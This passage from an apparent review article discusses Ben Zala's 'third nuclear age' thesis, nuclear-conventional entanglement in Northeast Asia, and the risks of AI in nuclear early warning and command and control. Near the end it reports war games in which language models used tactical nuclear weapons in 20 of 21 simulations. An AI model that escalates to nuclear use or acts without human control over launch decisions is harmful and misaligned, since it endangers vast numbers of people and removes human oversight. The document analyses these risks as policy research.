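| Activists and protestors | Austria, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Indonesia, Brazil |

In the 2021 article, the question was which of four futures would arrive. The book's forecast is that the age will consist of friction among the four groups, so several of those futures could be under way in different places. The book's placement of the United States is striking because the article described it as having a decisive lead in SNNW. Of the five technological transformers, only Israel is thought to have nuclear weapons. The article predicted that SNNW would spread beyond the nuclear-armed states, and countries without nuclear weapons that adopt SNNW are central to the book.

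In 2021, the thesis was that a third nuclear age was "possible" and that governments could still avoid it. In the book's introduction, Futter, Castelli and colleagues argue that we are now living in it. Futter also treats the change as having happened in his own book, *The Third Nuclear Age* (2026), which a bookseller lists for late December.

Other writers have adopted the name, some with different meanings. Akiyama uses it much as Futter and Zala do. Sohn (2026), writing about the US-South Korea alliance, defines the age by simultaneous nuclear competition with Russia and China, alongside North Korea's growing capabilities. Petersson Ivre (2025), in *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience*, emphasises China's emergence as a third nuclear superpower and the role of allies without nuclear weapons. A thesis that covers technology, geopolitics and norms can accommodate all of these meanings,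 but it is harder to test than the original claim that SNNW would matter as much as nuclear weapons.

### Entanglement in Northeast Asia and Australia's part in it

Zala has applied the thesis to his own region. *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on the Leicester project, lists two of his pieces from 2022. One is a journal article on Australia and hypersonic missiles, which he called "a capability in search of a mission". In the other, written for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), he urged a rethink of the proposal for nuclear-powered submarines, which Australia plans to acquire under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. They will carry no nuclear weapons, but attack submarines can hunt an opponent's missile submarines, so they too can affect its ability to retaliate.

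His main article on the region is about nuclear-conventional entanglement, the overlap of nuclear and conventional forces or their support systems, which means an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. For example, if an enemy bombs a command centre that controls both kinds of missile to stop the conventional ones, the government under attack knows only that it is losing control of its nuclear weapons and has to guess whether that was the purpose. James Acton, a US-based nuclear analyst, had shown how this kind of vulnerability could lead to early or accidental nuclear use. In Northeast Asia the problem involves four nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China and North Korea) as well as Japan and South Korea, which have advanced conventional missiles and defences.

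*Ben Zala reports on Northeast Asia's entanglement crisis* (Zala, 2024) summarises the article's argument that entanglement is driving a new nuclear arms race as well as making crises more dangerous, and that governments should give assurances as much attention as they now give threats. An assurance is a promise that an opponent will be safe if it holds back. Without one, a threat gives the opponent little reason to do so. The article was part of APLN's *Nuclear Weapon Use Risk Reduction*, a joint project on how a limited nuclear war in the region might begin and how to prevent one.

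He also proposes "crisis management interoperability" among allies that together have nuclear weapons and SNNW. Military interoperability usually means that allied forces can fight together. Zala wants allies to be able to send consistent signals in a crisis too. Suppose Washington pulled its bombers back to calm a confrontation with North Korea while Seoul readied conventional missiles that could hit North Korean launchers. Each decision might be reasonable on its own, but Pyongyang would have to decide which showed the alliance's intentions, and it might assume the worst.

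A 2021 brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, disputes that entanglement is so dangerous, calling the usual explanations of how it would cause nuclear escalation "logically inconsistent". This view gained some support in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones hit Russian strategic bombers at several air bases and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia's missiles and submarines were untouched, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. North Korea would have more reason to fear losing that ability in a similar attack because its force is much smaller.

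Scholars also disagree about what the allies should buy. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing nuclear weapons in nuclear deterrence*, argue for conventional counterforce in East Asia, partly because relying too heavily on nuclear weapons may worsen tensions between the United States and China. Zala shares their worry about nuclear weapons, but argues that conventional missiles that can destroy China's nuclear forces would also alarm Beijing and might be easier to use.

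The Australian Defence Department has since granted A$124,170 to a project led by Zala on how Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United States can coordinate their crisis signalling. Ankit Panda, Yee Kuang Heng and Suon Choi contribute from the three partner countries and join its dialogue sessions. Monash University said the project aimed to produce "concrete recommendations" that would help Defence maintain deterrence while avoiding nuclear crises. It was due to run from 10 September 2025 to 31 July 2026. In April 2026 Zala's Monash profile listed the project as active and showed no publications from it.

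## AI in nuclear command and control

Zala's 2024 article *Should AI stay or should AI go? First strike incentives & deterrence stability* extends his work on crises to AI in nuclear command and control. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and transmit or withhold orders to use nuclear weapons. The article appeared in a special issue of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* about AI and decisions to go to war. Toni Erskine of ANU edited the issue with Steven Miller, who directs the Harvard programme where Zala had been a fellow.

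### Automation and early warning

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, their introduction to the issue, Erskine and Miller describe two ways Zala thinks AI would give a state more reason to strike first. One is automation in military deployments, where a machine can use a weapon without a person deciding to. The other is AI that informs human decisions, particularly the assessment of early warnings of attack. In either case, the state might strike first with nuclear weapons or strategic non-nuclear weapons (SNNW).

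Zala argues that the loss of human caution and forbearance is a central problem with both automation and AI-assisted early warning. Unlike a machine, a person can hold back because of what Erskine and Miller call "glimmers of doubt". Automation leaves nobody to hesitate. With AI-assisted early warning, a person still decides but may believe the assessment too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question.

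In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and correctly judged it to be a false alarm. But one case cannot show that people are usually cautious. Leaders under pressure can be reckless, and a military could design a system to hold fire whenever the data were ambiguous, so Zala's argument depends partly on what militaries choose to build.

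Automation can also reduce the pressure to launch early. Erskine and Miller mention reports that Russia still has a Soviet-era "dead hand" launch system, meant to retaliate even if an attack has killed the country's leaders. A government that trusts such a system has less need to launch before incoming warheads arrive, though it accepts a greater risk of launching by mistake.

### A crisis with invented numbers

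An example shows how early warning and automation could each turn a precaution into a war. As before, states A and B each keep all their warheads at ten known bases, so striking first looks less dangerous than waiting once the chance of being attacked passes one in eight. A dispute at sea has turned violent, and A's leaders see a one in 100 chance that B is about to attack. B puts its bases on alert as a precaution. A's AI-assisted warning system raises the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and in 10 per cent of cases where it is not.

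In 1,000 such crises, B would be about to attack in ten, and the system would raise the alarm in nine of those. It would also raise the alarm in 99 of the other 990. Only nine of the 108 alarms, or one in 12, would be genuine. Leaders who worked this out would wait, because the chance of an attack would still be below one in eight, but others might mistake the system's 90 per cent detection rate for the chance of an attack, and strike.

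Now suppose A has automated its response, so that an alarm immediately launches conventional missiles accurate enough to destroy B's bases. A would start a war in 99 of the 1,000 crises even though B had no plan to attack. B's leaders, seeing their nuclear forces under fire, might use whatever nuclear weapons they had left.

The automation also affects B before any alarm sounds. If B's leaders know how A's system works, they have to allow for a one in ten chance that it will attack them by mistake. That is not far below one in eight, even before they add the chance that A will attack on purpose.

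### Why Zala judges AI together with SNNW

Zala restated his argument in a short policy brief for the Australian government on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. He wrote the brief alone, and it appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection of briefs from the research project behind the special issue. He writes that strategic non-nuclear weapons make deterrence more fragile and crisis signalling more complex, and that governments must assess AI against that background. He had already taken this position in a December 2023 seminar, which Australian National University's *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023) advertised.

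A false warning is most dangerous when the government receiving it already fears losing its nuclear forces. Strategic non-nuclear weapons and AI-aided tracking contribute to that fear, and a study of only the computers that handle launch orders would miss them.

Others have since made similar points. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons that target nuclear command systems as a danger in their own right. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes the debate as too narrowly focused on AI in nuclear command and calls the wider entanglement of nuclear and conventional missions "arguably more concerning". These are expert judgements about dangers that nobody has measured.

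Zala's recommendations also apply to countries without nuclear weapons. He wants risk assessments to cover early-warning intelligence and strategic non-nuclear weapons (SNNW) as well as launch orders, and to include the systems of non-nuclear allies such as Australia. Australian analysts could, for example, influence a nuclear decision by passing an AI-assisted warning to Washington.

### The uses he would allow

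Zala accepts some uses of AI in connection with nuclear weapons. He argues that pattern recognition can help a state detect anomalies better and so make it more confident that its forces would survive an attack. For instance, a navy might use it to notice signs that someone was following one of its missile submarines.

Zala would limit how governments use AI-assisted early-warning data, giving priority to calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack and verifying arms control agreements. Unlike a ballistic missile launch, an evasive manoeuvre can be reversed if the warning turns out to be false. A submarine, for example, can return to its patrol area.

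The limit would be hard to keep in a crisis, because a president who has seen a warning cannot forget it, even if the rules allow its use only for moving submarines. Evasive manoeuvres can also frighten an opponent, since a force that scatters to survive an attack may look like one preparing to launch.

His other priority is informal arms control. He recommends regular talks about the dangers and red lines, information-sharing arrangements, and more unilateral measures such as moratoriums. These steps are less ambitious than the American freeze on deployments that he and Futter proposed in 2021, and governments could start them without a treaty.

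### Holmes and Wheeler on empathy, Horowitz on confidence

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful in the same special issue. They argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis show "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that an opponent is acting out of fear and recognising that one's own actions may have caused it. AI might help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts would overlook. Holmes and Wheeler develop the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that some Soviet officials may have taken for preparations to attack.

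Holmes and Wheeler agree with Zala about automation and reject any proposal to let AI operate nuclear command and control. On human decisions, Zala is concerned with judging whether an attack is under way, for which leaders may have only minutes, whereas Holmes and Wheeler mostly address why an opponent is behaving as it is, which leaders can discuss for days. In the illustration, the AI they have in mind would help A's leaders see that B had put its bases on alert because it was frightened.

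The main disagreement is over whether AI is likely to make leaders more or less cautious. Automation bias could lead them to accept a reassuring analysis as readily as an alarming one, and either could be wrong. Holmes and Wheeler recognise part of this danger. They regard face-to-face contact as the usual source of trust and warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy. Their thought experiments are weak evidence that AI would have helped, because historians now know far more about what each side was thinking than any system could have known at the time. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation and bargaining.

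In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that whether a state will use AI dangerously depends on how confident it is in its second-strike forces. States that doubt their forces would survive a first strike are more likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed, while confident states have little reason to take risks. This reverses the direction of Zala's argument, which is that AI gives states a reason to strike first.

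Both can be true, and together they form a loop. SNNW make a state less confident that it can retaliate, so it automates, which gives its opponent more to fear from a mistake. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to modernise their arsenals because they perceive gaps in their deterrents. On Horowitz's theory, such doubts could also encourage them to take more risks with AI.

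Horowitz is more optimistic than Zala about human judgement. He thinks automation bias may decline as militaries gain experience with AI, though he also expects some improvements to make militaries overconfident. Early-warning crews can learn only so much from experience, because none has ever had to recognise a real nuclear attack.

### The policy report and the article's later use

Erskine's August 2025 report lists 22 researchers, including Zala. The Australian Defence Department funded the project, and senior officials discussed the draft recommendations with the researchers in July 2024. Each brief lists its own authors, and the group did not issue joint recommendations.

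Two other briefs besides Zala's are about nuclear weapons. Wheeler and Holmes recommend that governments balance AI analysis with human judgement and keep human oversight. Luba Zatsepina recommends that human operators always oversee AI in nuclear command and control, that governments regularly assess its risks, and that nuclear states exchange data and do joint safety research. She expects competition for better AI in nuclear command to cause an arms race, a danger Zala's brief discusses less.

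Some of the other briefs are relevant to his worry about human caution. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they generally trust AI, depending on factors such as its precision and whether humans oversee it. This somewhat supports the concern about automation bias, though a survey cannot show what officers would do during an alert. Yee-Kuang Heng, who also works on Zala's crisis-signalling project, recommends that Australia assign some of its analysts to challenge AI-assisted intelligence. The organisation would then not have to rely on the duty officer to question it.

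The special issue's editors have made the most visible use of Zala's article. Erskine and Miller contrast its warnings with Holmes and Wheeler's optimism, and compare its point about doubt with Neil Renic's argument that AI dulls people's sense of how tragic and unpredictable violence is. Erskine also included Zala's brief in a shorter version of the report for the UN Secretary-General. Academic use has been modest so far, with five Scopus citations listed on a Monash University page in April 2026. The article was the only one of the five publications on that page with AI in its title.

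### What governments have pledged

In 2022, the United States adopted a policy of keeping a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons. Press reports before the November 2023 summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping predicted a joint ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads, but the two leaders agreed only on the need for more talks. A year later, they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), who had argued for such commitments in 2024, call this "modest progress".

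Other nuclear-armed states have been less clear. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, found that the nuclear-weapon states seemed to agree implicitly that humans must make the final decision, but that not all had said so explicitly. Even if they all did, other governments could not easily check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change the software that handles its warnings without anyone outside noticing.

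Follow-up between Washington and Beijing was slow. In May 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) noted that President Donald Trump and Xi had only touched on AI the previous October and that no talks had followed. Chatham House urged the two leaders to tell each other how they saw the risks of nuclear escalation from AI, in *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to the regular dialogue that Zala recommends. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

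Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

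As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen agreement is broader than the 2024 one because it applies to all military decisions. It would therefore cover the use of SNNW, as Zala's approach requires. But being "involved" in a decision may mean less than controlling it.

Both agreements are also better suited to preventing automation than to making early warning safer. If a president orders a strike because of a false AI-assisted alarm, a human has still made the decision and the state has kept its promise. SIPRI (2025) warns that decision-support systems may push leaders to react faster and so raise the risk of miscalculation. Oversight is difficult because so many systems are involved. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Sethi, in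 *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, finds that militaries are increasingly integrating AI into nuclear command systems despite the broad consensus on human control.

### Whether more capable AI changes the argument

The strongest reason to think that better AI makes Zala's argument more pressing is that it could make a disarming strike cheaper. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, lists six requirements for such a strike, including a defence against surviving missiles. It argues that none is physically impossible, and that deterrence survives because meeting all six is enormously expensive. If AI made it much cheaper to find and destroy weapons, more governments would have reason to doubt that their forces were safe.

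Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more reassuring, concluding in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They discuss whether it could locate all of an opponent's weapons, disable its command networks or greatly improve missile defences. As with strategic non-nuclear weapons (SNNW), though, the fear that AI will end deterrence could drive policy even if it never does.

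In war games at King's College London, models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 simulations, according to The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026). This is a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but it is weak evidence about models that only advise people, and stronger models have since replaced those in the study. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch, and argues that the danger lies in arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. If that is right, Zala's warning about automation applies mainly to strategic non-nuclear weapons, and his concern about early warning matters more.

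Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that better AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some contexts. More accurate warning systems would also produce fewer false alarms, which seems to weaken Zala's case.

The illustration also suggests that a more accurate warning system could lead to more mistaken strikes. If A improved its system so that it raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of cases instead of 10, 1,000 crises would produce about ten false alarms, down from 99, along with the nine genuine ones. Almost half of all alarms would then be genuine. Careful leaders would have waited under the old system, because the chance of attack was only one in 12. Under the new one, the chance would be far above the one-in-eight threshold for striking, so they might strike, and about half of those strikes would be responses to false alarms.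 If both states kept half their warheads on hidden submarines, the threshold would be nearly seven in ten, and the same leaders could still wait.
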